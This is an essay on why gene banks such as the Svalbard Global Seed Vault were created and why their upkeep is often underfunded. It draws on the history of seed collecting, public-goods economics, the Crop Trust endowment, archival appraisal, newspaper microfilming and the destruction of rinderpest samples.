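The United States opened its National Seed Storage Laboratory in Colorado in 1958. Curry (2022), in *The history of seed banking and the hazards of backup*, traces the campaign for it to officials who were tired of seeing collected plants wasted. American expeditions had brought home thousands of plant varieties, but breeders had thrown most of them away when they found no immediate use for them. The Cold War made replacements harder to get because it slowed exchanges with the Soviet Union and China, which had been important sources.

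The laboratory's walls could reportedly withstand an atomic blast three miles away, and the government chose a site far from Washington partly because it feared an attack. But officials thought of the laboratory as a reserve for breeders and did not want spare copies of the seeds. When a senator asked whether it would take two of each, like Noah, they assured him that it would hold one small package of each variety. They relied on a strong building and trained staff to keep the seeds alive.

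### Fear of losing old varieties

In the late 1960s, farmers in Asia and Latin America were rapidly replacing local varieties with a few high-yielding ones, a change known as the Green Revolution. Experts convened by FAO in 1967 called this progress "inevitable and essential" but also "a calamitous deprivation", because breeders would lose the raw material for future varieties. They wanted to collect the old varieties before they disappeared, without slowing the spread of the new ones.

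Disasters could speed up the loss. After drought and crop failure in Afghanistan in 1970–71, thousands of tons of newer seed came into the country, according to the 1974 survey. Breeders also added to the loss by discarding older material they didn't expect to need.

In 1970, a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop, worth roughly $1 billion. Most of the country's hybrid maize shared a genetic feature that seed companies used because it saved them from removing the plants' male flowers by hand. The same feature made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus.

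The blight was a stronger argument for crop diversity than for gene banks. Seed companies solved the problem within a couple of years by going back to ordinary maize, which they still had, so no one needed a rare landrace from a freezer. Still, the epidemic made officials worry about how uniform American crops had become. In 1973 a government advisory committee on the subject reversed the policy of the 1950s by calling it essential to copy whole seed collections, perhaps at separate sites.

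FAO's experts had already come to favour keeping duplicate seed collections. Curry links this to Cold War planning, in which governments stored duplicate records in remote vaults and engineers built spare parts and routes into missile and communications systems. The timing fits, though Curry notes that seed scientists had not yet adopted the word "backup". FAO's experts also had a simpler reason to want duplicates, because collections kept losing seed. An FAO survey published in 1970 found that only 28.5% of the centres holding collections had or used special storage, and experts described losses to one another, including the "shocking attrition" of a world sorghum collection.

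Copying seed was also cheaper than fixing the institutions that were losing it. Curry argues that security came to depend on copies because institutions often lacked the money to look after the originals. In Culture and Agriculture's *Interview with Dr Helen Curry*, she describes most seed banking as a narrow technical response to broader social and economic worries. A government could freeze old varieties without asking whether farming had to change in a way that endangered them.

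### Nine regional centres or one for every country?

Experts first proposed a small international system. CGIAR's *Proposal to Establish a Network of Genetic Resources Centres* (1971) called for eleven regional centres, in countries that allowed plant material to be exchanged. In March 1972, a working group led by Otto Frankel, an Australian wheat breeder, met in Beltsville, Maryland. Its report, CGIAR's *The Collection, Evaluation and Conservation of Plant Genetic Resources* (1972), recommended a global network of regional and crop centres. Each of the nine regional centres would have a gene bank.

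The funders' technical advisers thought nine too ambitious and cut the initial number to three. Some funders doubted that they needed even three, since CGIAR's existing research centres might be able to do all the work. One adviser warned that the programme could become "a very large bill indeed".

The sums were small at first. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom together put $225,000 into a central fund for 1974, and the Rockefeller Foundation offered up to $100,000. FAO budgeted $350,000 over two years, and the UN's environment programme gave $203,000 over two years for emergency collecting and training. That comes to about $600,000 a year, roughly 2% of what donors gave CGIAR's research centres in 1974. The total excludes regional centres that Germany and Sweden offered to finance directly.

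Countries built far more gene banks than the experts had proposed. Cary Fowler, the former head of the Crop Trust, points out that more than 850 national gene banks now exist. He argues that conservation never required so many, and that governments built them for political reasons, having come to treat crop diversity as national property instead of a common heritage. The Convention on Biological Diversity endorsed the principle of national ownership in the 1990s. Fowler gives the example of a country that gives away five samples and receives three. It may think it has lost two, when it still has its own five and now has eight in total.

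Fowler also argues that gene banks grew largely by collecting samples from one another. Long-term stores held just over 2 million accessions in the mid-1980s and 6.2 million by 1996. CGIAR's centres were collecting only 1,000 to 5,000 new samples a year in that period. Even 5,000 a year for a decade would account for little more than 1% of the increase.

This calculation leaves out what national programmes collected for themselves, and the two totals may not cover the same kinds of store. But FAO reached a similar conclusion in 2010, when it attributed much of the growth in the world's collections to exchange and unplanned duplication.

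The contrast between nine and 850 is less fair, because each regional centre in the Beltsville plan would have led a network of national centres that collected seed, stored it for short periods and regenerated it. CGIAR's centres would also have looked after particular crops. The experts therefore expected many countries to hold seed, though not to build their own long-term stores. Fowler also has a stake in the argument, since the Crop Trust was set up to support the kind of concentrated system he prefers.

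### Why countries wanted their own seed

Poorer countries had reasons to distrust a system run from abroad. In 1979 the Canadian activist Pat Mooney accused the new network of taking "national genetic treasures from the Third World" to be stored elsewhere. Rubber was a familiar precedent. In the 19th century Henry Wickham took seeds from the Brazilian Amazon, and British colonies in Asia built an industry from them. The 1974 historical survey for the network's own board acknowledged that most of the benefits of crop collecting had so far gone to richer countries.

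The board required the collectors it paid to leave duplicate samples in every country they visited. This met part of Mooney's complaint, but seed is much more useful to a country with cold stores and plant breeders. Peres (2019) summarises several scholars who argue that the first seed banks put the interests of breeders and agricultural companies first. The network's early priorities are consistent with this view. Its board began with wheat, rice, groundnuts, sorghum and millets, and judged collections by how useful they would be to breeders. Poor people also eat these crops, so serving breeders could still help them.

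Rich countries also distrusted foreign supplies. The United States built its laboratory partly because it could no longer rely on seed from the Soviet Union and China. Later experience supported this caution. When Norwegian researchers asked the seed treaty's members for samples, as described earlier, only about a third sent any. A country that closed its gene bank and relied on its neighbours would be taking a risk. Every refusal to share also gives other countries another reason to keep their own copies.

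Some groups want farmers, rather than states or companies, to control seed. Boschen (2022) compares Svalbard with three other seed banks. One of these belongs to a Palestinian farming organisation and exists to support food sovereignty, meaning people's control over their own food supply.

### How Norway came to build the vault

Norway first offered to build an international seed store on Svalbard in 1989, five years after the Nordic countries began keeping their spare seed in a coal mine there. Marte Qvenild reports in *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* that the offer failed amid the dispute between rich and poor countries over who controlled plant genetic resources.

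Noragric and Nordic Gene Bank's *Study to Assess the Feasibility of Establishing a Svalbard Arctic Seed Depository* (2004) gives four reasons for the failure:

- Governments had not agreed on the legal status of seeds.
- The store would have relied on permafrost at about −3.5 °C, much warmer than the international standard.
- Some people thought Svalbard was exposed to military action in the Cold War.
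- Nobody had set aside money to run it.

In 2004 CGIAR wrote to Norway encouraging it to reconsider the idea, according to FoodNavigator's *Norway launches seed bank to safeguard global crops* (2006). By then the Cold War was over, the Crop Trust was being set up and had expressed interest in helping to pay, and the new design included cooling machines. Most importantly, countries had adopted a treaty in 2001 that set common rules for access to crop seeds, which made it possible to build an international store without first settling who could use what was in it.

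Fowler chaired the committee that wrote the feasibility study. The heads of the Nordic gene bank and of the successor to the American seed laboratory were members, and the Crop Trust's interim head sat in as an observer. They knew the subject well, but their institutions stood to use the vault, run it or help fund it.

The plan closely fits the insurance motive because the vault would hold only second backups and return them only as a last resort. The committee rejected a coal mine because of the risk of fire, explosion and roof collapse. It also required depositors to make their seed available under the treaty, so that the vault would serve the world and not just the owners.

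The committee estimated that construction would cost about NOK 17 million and advised the government to allow 20 million, less than half of what Norway eventually spent. It called the cost trivial compared with the benefit, but did not estimate the chance of a disaster or the value of the seeds the vault might save. It gave a formula with eight variables for the number of samples the vault should hold, then settled on "a reasonable guess" of two to three million.

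Norway gained a good deal diplomatically from the vault, though it had little need of it for its own seeds, which were already backed up in the mine. At a conference the day before the 2008 opening, FAO's director-general called the vault one of the most "impressive acts in the service of humanity", according to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, the agriculture ministry's summary of the event. Mooney, who had attacked the gene bank network in 1979, also praised Norway, though he warned that farmers, scientists and governments still lacked trust in one another.

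Such praise doesn't prove that Norway built the vault to be praised. At the same conference, its agriculture minister promised yearly payments to help farmers in poor countries conserve crops, and called this "pay-back" for the farmers who had created crop diversity. Norway would have had less reason to promise the payments if it had wanted only a famous building, though they also earned it goodwill.

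Svalbard's legal status may have added to its appeal. A 1920 treaty gives Norway sovereignty over the islands but bans naval bases and fortifications there, and requires Norway to treat citizens of the other member countries equally. A peaceful international project is a convenient way for Norway to be active there. The feasibility study mentions the treaty only as a reason for depositors to trust the site, so this motive is a guess.

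### Animal cells and computer code

Kurt Benirschke started freezing animal cells in San Diego before anyone could use them to clone an endangered mammal. His collection, the Frozen Zoo, displayed a saying attributed to the historian Daniel Boorstin: "You must collect things for reasons you don't yet understand." People often quote the saying to explain why the collection exists, and cloning later seemed to confirm it.

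But Benirschke also had reasons he already understood. He studied chromosomes, the structures that carry an animal's DNA, and had worked on an atlas comparing them across mammals. This work required living cells from many species. Freezing the leftover cells cost little more and let him study an animal again after it died. Because the collection came out of his research and might also be useful in the future, it was much easier to justify than one with no present use.

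Publicity played a larger part in GitHub's code vault. The company gave programmers whose code went into the Arctic mine a badge to display on their GitHub profiles. If GitHub had mainly wanted to protect its customers' work, it would have needed copies it could update and restore quickly, which is hard to do with a fixed snapshot on film. The wider programme did have a practical purpose, because GitHub also worked with the Internet Archive and Software Heritage, a French-led code archive, which save newer code, but the mine got most of the attention.

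A vault in Svalbard can attract publicity even when its contents hardly matter. In 2020 the biscuit brand Oreo built a small one there to protect its biscuits and recipe from an asteroid. The joke worked because the seed vault had made Svalbard a symbol of careful planning for the end of the world.

### When the motives point in different directions

The expectation that breeders would use the seed best explains which crops founders collected, but not how they spent their money afterwards. Founders who wanted breeders to use the seed should have paid to test and describe it, but most samples remained untested. A 1984 study found general agreement that breeders made little use of gene banks. Founders seem to have sincerely believed that breeders would need the seed, while leaving others to make it useful.

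Collections were deliberately copied to distant places as insurance, but most duplication was unplanned. Where planned and unplanned copying overlap, the number of copies can look excessive. In 2010 FAO reported that CIMMYT had copies of 33% of ICARDA's barley and that other gene banks had copies of 65%, before ICARDA completed another set for Svalbard. Those extra copies proved useful after the war in Syria, but nobody had worked out beforehand how many sets barley needed.

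Free storage at Svalbard is a good test of whether countries care more about insurance or control. Fowler singles out China, Ethiopia, India, Iran, Japan and Russia for failing to back up their national collections there. A government that wanted only insurance would have little reason to refuse, but the condition that depositors share their seed may deter one that wants control. India has built its own high-altitude seed store in the Himalayas, so it has some insurance without depending on Norway.

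Reputation explains more about the few famous vaults than about ordinary gene banks, most of which are little-known cold rooms. Publicity can influence where a famous vault is built, how it is designed and when deposits are made.

### Would people pay just to know that the seeds exist?

Economists usually measure existence value by asking people what they would pay to protect something. In the best-known survey, conducted after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, Richard Carson and colleagues asked 1,043 Americans whether they would pay a one-off tax to prevent another such spill. The median answer was about $31 per household, or $2.8 billion nationwide, although most respondents would never visit the coast.

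Such surveys have serious weaknesses. People don't have to hand over the money, so they may promise more than they would pay. They may also be expressing general support for a good cause. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the implied value of one bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

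Both sides had money at stake. Alaska commissioned the oil spill survey for its case against Exxon, and Exxon sponsored much of the research that criticised the method. In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that surveys could give courts a useful starting point for estimating damages if they met strict conditions.

The bird result is the most awkward for gene banks. If people would pay about the same to save 2,000 varieties as 200,000, their answers may justify having a collection but can't show how large it should be. Few people could name a single accession, so respondents are probably valuing the idea of saving crops rather than any particular packet of seeds.

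Diwakar Poudel and Fred Johnsen surveyed 107 farming households in Nepal and found that farmers would pay an average of $4.18 a year to conserve a rice landrace in the fields and $2.20 to conserve it in a gene bank. These amounts aren't pure existence value, because the farmers might grow the rice. The difference suggests that they valued a variety more when it was being grown than when it was stored. Founders who cared mainly about the plants themselves might have felt the same way, but most founders put far more effort into freezing old varieties than into helping farmers keep growing them.

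Concern for descendants is easier to find in the plans for Svalbard. The feasibility study proposed an inner structure that would last 200 years, and the Crop Trust said it intended to fund the vault in perpetuity. Under ordinary discounting, benefits to people living that far ahead would count for almost nothing. But solid rock and thick concrete also reassure depositors now, and the extra cost of a durable building is small compared with the cost of staff and electricity over two centuries.

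## Why is upkeep neglected after the building opens?

Founders pay for a gene bank's building once, but someone has to pay to test and regrow the seed for as long as the collection exists. This upkeep often goes unfunded. National gene banks have no budget to regenerate about 13% of their accessions. Among data repositories that closed for known reasons, most did so because of funding problems or reorganisation, not technical trouble.

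Much of the evidence on why upkeep is neglected comes from studies of voters, homeowners and charity donors, who face a similar choice between paying a little now and risking a bigger loss later. None of these studies involved seeds, so they apply to gene banks only by analogy.

### Voters reward relief more than preparation

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) reports that the US president's party gains votes when the government pays people after a disaster, but not when it spends money preparing for one. Healy and Malhotra combined county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They compared each county with its own record in other years and allowed for national swings.

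Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

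Healy and Malhotra also estimated that when a county received 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Nationally, 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle. Including later cycles raises the total to about $15, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value each year.

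The $15 figure is rough, with a statistical margin of error alone that runs from about $3 to $27. It is also an average, so if governments do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would prevent less damage than the average.

Disaster relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they started and finished within one presidential term, so slow results are probably not the main reason voters fail to reward them. On this evidence, gene banks are in a weak position, because testing old barley gives no one a direct payment. For the same reason, even a dramatic rescue of a gene bank might not win votes.

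In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do care about prevention. In their national surveys of Americans, large majorities wanted more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less disaster relief, and favoured candidates who pursued it. The respondents were not a random sample, but the findings were consistent with real votes, in which ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

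Both studies can be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions. Gilens and his co-authors suggest that voters hear less about prevention than about relief. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If the same is true of gene banks, a minister who skips maintenance does so because voters say little about it, not because they oppose it. News outlets report the opening of a vault but usually not the replacement of a compressor in its cold room.

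### People drop insurance they haven't used

In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Meyer and Kunreuther (2017) blame poor preparation for disasters on six habits of mind. People look only a short way ahead, forget past disasters, underestimate their own risk, stick with what they are already doing, consider only a few of the facts and copy their neighbours. It is easier to show that people underinsure than to show which habit is responsible.

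Experiments on insurance give mixed results. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes laboratory studies in which people preferred to insure against likely small losses and tended to refuse cover for rare large ones. In one, participants ran an imaginary farm for five hours, and their pay depended on how well they did. Many seemed to treat insurance as an investment, so they saw a policy that never paid out as a waste of money.

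A later experiment found the opposite. Participants, who could lose money they had just earned in a quiz, bought more insurance against rarer losses when the average loss was the same. Rarity alone therefore may not put people off, but repetition might. In *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard*, participants bought insurance less often when they faced the same risk over many periods. Their situation is closer to that of a gene bank's funder, who has to decide again every year.

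Field data show more clearly that people drop their insurance. Of 841,000 new American flood policies issued in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, a third after four years and a fifth after eight, according to Kunreuther's figures in Carrier Management (2013), a trade publication. *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012) covers all the programme's policies from 2001 to 2009 and finds that people typically kept a new policy for two to four years. Some policyholders must have moved house, so not every lapse was a mistake.

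Price doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Wagner (2022) found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk flood zones bought insurance, even though premiums were two-thirds of the cost of covering them. *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that when the government raised premiums for a heavily subsidised group, about a quarter cancelled their policies, which were still cheaper than a fair rate. The cancellations closely followed bad press about the reform.

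Most people also did not seem to be counting on disaster aid. Kunreuther and Slovic's field survey covered 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. A surprisingly large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid after a disaster. Many knew little about the risk or the available insurance.

A government that has paid for safety duplicates for 20 years without needing them is much like a homeowner who has never made an insurance claim. The comparison is limited because, unlike most homeowners, the government has specialists to advise it.

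Meyer and Kunreuther's remedies may apply to vaults and archives better than their diagnosis does. One is to describe a risk over a longer period. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a flood is a 22% chance over 25 years. Another is to offer policies that run for several years or renew automatically, so that protection continues unless someone decides to end it.

### Donors dislike paying for overheads

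People give more to a charity when someone else has already paid its overheads (administrative and fundraising costs). Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014) tested this in *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes, asking them to help fund projects that cost $20,000 each. The foundation randomly divided the recipients into four groups of 10,000 and told three of the groups about a private donor's $10,000 gift.

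| What the letter said about the $10,000 | Share who gave | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4% | $8,040 |
| It was a first contribution to the project | 4.8% | $13,220 |
| It would match other gifts dollar for dollar | 4.4% | $12,210 |
| It covered all the overheads | 8.6% | $23,120 |

A foundation's appeal raised 75% more when a private donor's $10,000 gift was described as paying for overheads than when the same gift was described as a first contribution. The amounts raised don't include the gift itself.

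In a laboratory experiment that helps explain this neglect, 449 students each chose which of two charities should receive $100. With no overheads, 73% picked a charity that provides clean water. When half the money would go on overheads, 49% did. When the overheads were just as high but someone else had covered them, 71% did. High overheads therefore put students off because they wanted their own money to go to the cause, not because the charity looked inefficient.

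The experiment did not compare buildings with maintenance, so it does not prove that donors favour buildings. Donors might be happy to pay for regrowing seed if a charity explained that this is the main work of a gene bank, as teaching is of a school. But a bias towards buildings is plausible because a donor can point to a new cold room, while paying for electricity makes no visible change to the collection.

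Small donors also matter little to the largest crop collections, which depend on governments. Crop Trust's *Future Funding of CGIAR Genebanks* (2018) reports that governments increasingly prefer to restrict their money to particular activities, and that foundations, which are themselves funded by endowments, are reluctant to contribute to another organization's endowment.

### Why countries leave a shared backup to others

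Suppose two countries can each pay 4 a year towards a shared backup. Each payment makes the backup more reliable, which is worth 3 to each country, whoever paid.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 1, B gains 3 |
| A doesn't pay | A gains 3, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

If country B pays, country A gets 3 by not paying and 2 by paying. If B doesn't pay, A gets 0 by not paying and loses 1 by paying. A is better off not paying in both cases, and so is B, so neither pays and both get 0, when they could have had 2 each. Economists call the backup a public good because countries benefit whether or not they contribute, and use the term "free riding" for benefiting without paying.

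If a payment of c is worth b to each of n countries, the group gains when n × b is greater than c, but a country paying alone gains only when b is greater than c. The more countries share a backup, the wider the range of payments that would benefit the group but not a country paying alone.

By contrast, a country can have enough reason to maintain a unique national collection even if others benefit without paying. Suppose A holds barley that nobody else has, and keeping it alive costs 4 and is worth 6 to A's own farmers and breeders. A gains 2 by paying and nothing by neglecting the seed, whatever B does, because there is no other copy to fall back on.

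That incentive fails if most of the users are abroad. If the barley is worth 3 to A and 3 to B, A will let it die, even though the two countries together would gain 2 by saving it. A copy in B can also weaken the incentive. If A could get its seed back from B at a cost of 1, it would lose only 1 instead of 6 by neglecting the barley at home. Countries that distrust their neighbours are less likely to rely on copies abroad and neglect their own seed, but they also keep more duplicates than the world needs.

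The Crop Trust's donor list roughly fits this game's prediction. According to Crop Trust (2026), only 17 governments had paid into its endowment by 30 June 2026, and Germany, the United States, Norway and the United Kingdom had supplied three-quarters of the total. China and France had given nothing. Large countries may contribute because their own breeders gain enough to justify the cost, meaning that b is greater than c for them.

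Countries missing from the list aren't necessarily free riding. Many are poor, and some pay in other ways. Canada gave $9 million towards the Crop Trust's operating costs but nothing to the endowment, and many governments fund international gene banks through CGIAR.

### Why decay goes unnoticed

Dead seed looks much like live seed, so a gene bank can report growth while its collection deteriorates. Suppose a gene bank starts with 10,000 healthy accessions, adds 300 healthy ones a year, and regenerates none. If 4% of its healthy accessions fall below the viability standard each year, after ten years it will have 13,000 accessions, 30% more than it started with, but only about 9,200 will be healthy.

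A manager who skips testing saves money immediately, and 10 to 15 years can pass between tests. By the time someone discovers any damage, the manager may have left. Even an honest manager has a reason to put off testing, since a bad result means the gene bank must pay for regeneration, and it may not have the money.

Funders can make this worse by rewarding growth. An external review published by Crop Trust (2025) cites the rise in Svalbard's holdings, from 320,000 accessions to 1.3 million, as evidence that the endowment works. The rise shows that gene banks are sending duplicates, but not how many of the seeds would grow.

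The Crop Trust has a better measure for the gene banks it supports. It sets a target of having 90% of accessions available to send out, which requires enough live, healthy seed, so a gene bank can't rely on new arrivals to hide its losses. The Trust also makes long-term funding depend on performance. AfricaRice, a CGIAR centre, qualified for a long-term agreement only after an outside review of its gene bank.

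### How the Crop Trust's endowment works

An endowment is meant to pay for upkeep without a new appeal to voters or donors each year. The Crop Trust invests its donors' money and may withdraw up to 4% of the fund's average value over the previous twelve quarters. In 2024, 67% of the withdrawal went to gene banks, 13% to shared services such as data systems, and 20% to the Crop Trust's own operations. The endowment financed 54% of the Crop Trust's gene bank grants that year, up from 10% in 2015.

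Averaging over three years softens the effect of market declines. The fund fell from $366 million at the end of 2020 to $277 million at the end of 2022, but the 2022 withdrawal, about $11 million, was the largest of the decade to 2024.

Steady money is valuable to research centres whose other income can change quickly. ICARDA received $10.2 million from CGIAR's pooled funding in 2025, down 27% from the year before. Funders can also protect upkeep without an endowment. When CGIAR (2026) revised its spending plans, it left gene banks at $26.47 million while the figures for some other programmes fell by about a quarter.

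Crop Trust reports that the fund was worth $398 million at the end of 2025, after an investment return of 14.3%. The latest 2026 figure, $302.3 million on 30 June, is not comparable because it counts the total the fund has received since it began, without the returns on its main investments. It does include $5.5 million in gains from investing a cheap German loan.

Without those gains, contributions come to $296.8 million. They were $297 million at the end of 2024, according to the external review, which implies that donors added almost nothing in the next 18 months. The Crop Trust credits both markets and new contributions for the fund's growth in 2025, but on these figures nearly all of that growth came from markets.

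### How much the endowment needs

In 2018 the Crop Trust estimated that it would need $850 million:

| Purpose | Endowment needed | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| International collections | $500 million | $20 million |
| Nationally held collections of global significance | $250 million | $10 million |
| Shared data systems, planning and administration | $100 million | $4 million |

At the end of 2025 the fund had less than half of the full amount and was about $100 million short of what the international collections alone required. The Crop Trust had hoped to reach $500 million by 2022. Under its more cautious scenario, in which donors gave $30 million a year, the fund would have reached $375 million by then, nearly $100 million more than it actually had.

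These targets are uncertain too. About $400 million of the first $500 million was for CGIAR's gene banks. Koo and colleagues had earlier estimated the cost of conserving and distributing CGIAR's seed at $149 million, in 2000 dollars. Inflation explains only part of the difference. The 2018 figure was based partly on gene banks' actual spending, and it included crops that are expensive to keep as living plants. The overall target is still $850 million, although prices have risen since 2018.

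The Crop Trust now aims for $625 million by 2030. If investment returns only covered withdrawals, donors would have to give about $45 million a year for five years. They gave an average of $13.7 million a year between 2015 and 2024, and $37.7 million in the best year. Strong markets would reduce the amount needed, but the review still calls the target challenging. Among staff, 52% thought $850 million was achievable, compared with 71% of the board.

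The Crop Trust has struggled to find new kinds of donor. In February 2018 it tried to interest very rich people with a trip to Svalbard led by Martha Stewart, the American television presenter. Governments had supplied about 95% of its endowment by then, and the share was about the same at the end of 2024. Many governments are now cutting foreign aid, and the United States, the endowment's second-largest donor, has dismantled its aid agency.

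Paying out 4% a year forever also requires returns of 4% above inflation. The review gives an average return of 4.38% a year for 2016 to 2024. Unless that figure is already adjusted for inflation, withdrawing the full 4% every year would have reduced the fund's buying power, and only new gifts could have made up the loss.

### Which collections the endowment leaves out

The Crop Trust's endowment mainly supports the international gene banks, the Svalbard vault and a few other collections, such as a Pacific one in Fiji. National gene banks hold most of the world's accessions, but the Trust supports them mostly through temporary projects. One project works with 15 national gene banks, and another supports those of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia.

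These are the collections with the worst upkeep problems. A project can clear a backlog of old seed, but the next round of tests may come due after its funding ends. Even the full $850 million would cover only unique material from priority crops in national collections, and the rest would still depend on national budgets.

The performance rules give gene banks a good reason to improve, but those in the worst condition can't qualify for permanent support until someone pays to repair them. The Crop Trust does give upgrading grants, which can help weak gene banks qualify.

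### Paying forever for the wrong things

A permanent fund can also keep paying for seed that isn't worth keeping. An owner who pays every year has a regular reason to ask whether a sample still justifies its cost. An endowment removes some of that pressure, so it protects poor collections from sensible budget cuts as well as protecting good ones from careless cuts.

The Crop Trust's board approves withdrawals from its endowment every year, and its agreements require gene banks to meet standards. But the main targets measure whether seed is alive, duplicated and documented, not how diverse it is, so a gene bank could meet all of them with thousands of near-identical breeding lines.

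Keeping too much dry seed is a fairly cheap mistake. CIMMYT decided to archive 36,300 old barley and wheat accessions. Pardey and colleagues calculated that storing one more wheat accession indefinitely would cost $9.51. At that rate, keeping all of them would require an endowment of about $345,000 at 1990s prices. The same number of maize accessions would require about $3 million.

Gifts tied to a single crop carry more risk. In 2018 the Crop Trust was trying to raise endowment money from the coffee industry for coffee collections, and was planning the same for tea. Companies may give more readily to conserve a crop they sell, but if they restrict the money permanently, it can't move to rice or yams when those need it more. A donor could avoid this by endowing a gene bank's work as a whole and letting curators keep the money they save by dropping accessions that are no longer worth the cost.

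## When do people destroy the original or keep only a record?

People often destroy an original once they have a cheaper record that serves their purpose. They tend to keep it when they think the record would lose something they care about. Seed vaults and frozen zoos give a biased picture of these choices because they are the collections that survived, and people rarely report on collections they threw away. National archives are a useful check because they have written rules for what to destroy as well as what to keep.

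### How archives choose what to destroy

The US government permanently keeps only about 3% of the records it creates, according to an estimate in the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal*. Officials create most records for short-term tasks, such as ordering supplies, and have no use for them afterwards.

Archivists call this choice "appraisal". The National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) distinguishes a record's "business use value" to the agency that made it from its "archival value", its lasting worth to the country. A memo explaining why officials approved a dam may have archival value, but an invoice for printer paper does not.

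The National Archives lets agencies destroy even important evidence once they no longer need it, including most records of what officials did or how federal actions affected the nation.

According to an older copy of the National Archives' *Appraisal policy*, appraisers consider whether the information is unique, how usable the records are, how many there are, what they would cost to maintain and whether a sample would do instead of the whole set. A gene bank curator should ask much the same about one more packet of seed. But gene banks have a better reason than archives to keep things that look worthless, because an archivist can read a file and see that it is a routine order, while a curator can't tell by looking at barley whether it will resist a future disease.

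### Newspapers on microfilm

Libraries ran out of room for newspapers, and many chose to keep photographs of them instead. In *The Great Newspaper Caper*, the archives scholar Richard Cox quotes a 1901 Library of Congress report describing unbound papers piled six feet deep on the floor. In the 1930s, the library began putting newspapers on microfilm, which stores tiny photographs of the pages on reels. Within three decades it relied on film almost entirely. American libraries often cut volumes apart to film them, then sold or pulped the paper.

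In *Double Fold* (2001), the novelist Nicholson Baker attacked libraries for discarding originals after filming them. The title comes from a test for brittle paper, in which a librarian folds the corner of a page back and forth to see whether it breaks. Baker argued that administrators welcomed the results as an excuse to free up shelves. According to *Don't Fold Up* (Cox, 2001), he also complained that many films were poor copies, that they usually left out some editions of big-city papers, and that once a film existed, other libraries threw away their own copies of the newspaper. *The Abbey Newsletter* recounts that Baker spent his savings and borrowed money to buy old newspapers that libraries were discarding.

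Winston Tabb of the Library of Congress replied that newsprint is acidic and that film had saved millions of pages that would otherwise have crumbled. Film also let people read the papers without travelling to the library. A letter to The New York Review of Books said that a researcher can borrow a reel from another library, but that libraries never lend the original volumes.

Cox mainly objected that no library can save everything. He suggested keeping only a small share of original newspapers, those with "intrinsic value". Archivists use this term for records whose physical form has qualities that no copy would preserve.

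Baker had some expert support on the condition of the paper. Ellen McCrady, a preservation specialist, said newsprint stays strong if libraries protect it from light, heat, damp and rough handling. Colin Webb of the National Library of Australia had seen some papers decay quickly but had just as often found 100-year-old issues in good condition. He also thought his profession had sometimes won support by telling "half-truths (probably nine-tenth truths)". Cox concedes that libraries made some bad microfilms and overstated some of their arguments.

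The librarians' reply is a good argument against keeping every copy in every library, but a much weaker one against keeping one original somewhere. At a 1989 conference, Donald Farren proposed that national libraries conserve at least one original copy of every newspaper, but found little support. A library can sensibly discard its copies if another library is keeping a set, just as a gene bank can discard maize that another gene bank holds. But without an agreement about who will keep the last set, every library may discard its own.

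### Sequencing and destroying rinderpest

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, killed 80% to 90% of the animals in herds with no immunity. FAO and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) declared it eradicated in 2011, ten years after the last confirmed outbreak. That year, 44 laboratories in 35 countries reported that they still had material containing the virus (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022, *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*). Farmers had stopped vaccinating, so an escape from any of these laboratories could have started a new epidemic.

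The Pirbright Institute, a British centre for research on livestock viruses, had the oldest and largest archive of rinderpest samples. Its scientists had never studied most of them in detail. *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* (King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues, 2020) explains why they didn't simply destroy the samples. Related viruses might one day spread to cattle, which no longer have immunity to rinderpest, and information from the old samples could then be useful.

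The solution was to record each virus's full genetic sequence before destroying the samples. Lab News' *A very positive destruction* reports that WOAH offered to support the sequencing if the laboratory then destroyed the samples. The team extracted genetic material from every distinct sample, read it in short fragments and used software to piece together each genome of about 15,900 letters. This produced 123 genomes, covering 51 different wild viruses and three types of vaccine.

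The Pirbright Institute destroyed its last archived stocks of rinderpest virus on 14 June 2019, bringing the total destroyed to more than 2,500 samples (Pirbright Institute, *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples*, 2019). But the project allowed it to keep a minimal number of reference samples, and King and colleagues say they destroyed "almost all" of the virus. WOAH renewed Pirbright's approval to hold rinderpest material for another three years in May 2026 (WOAH, 2026).

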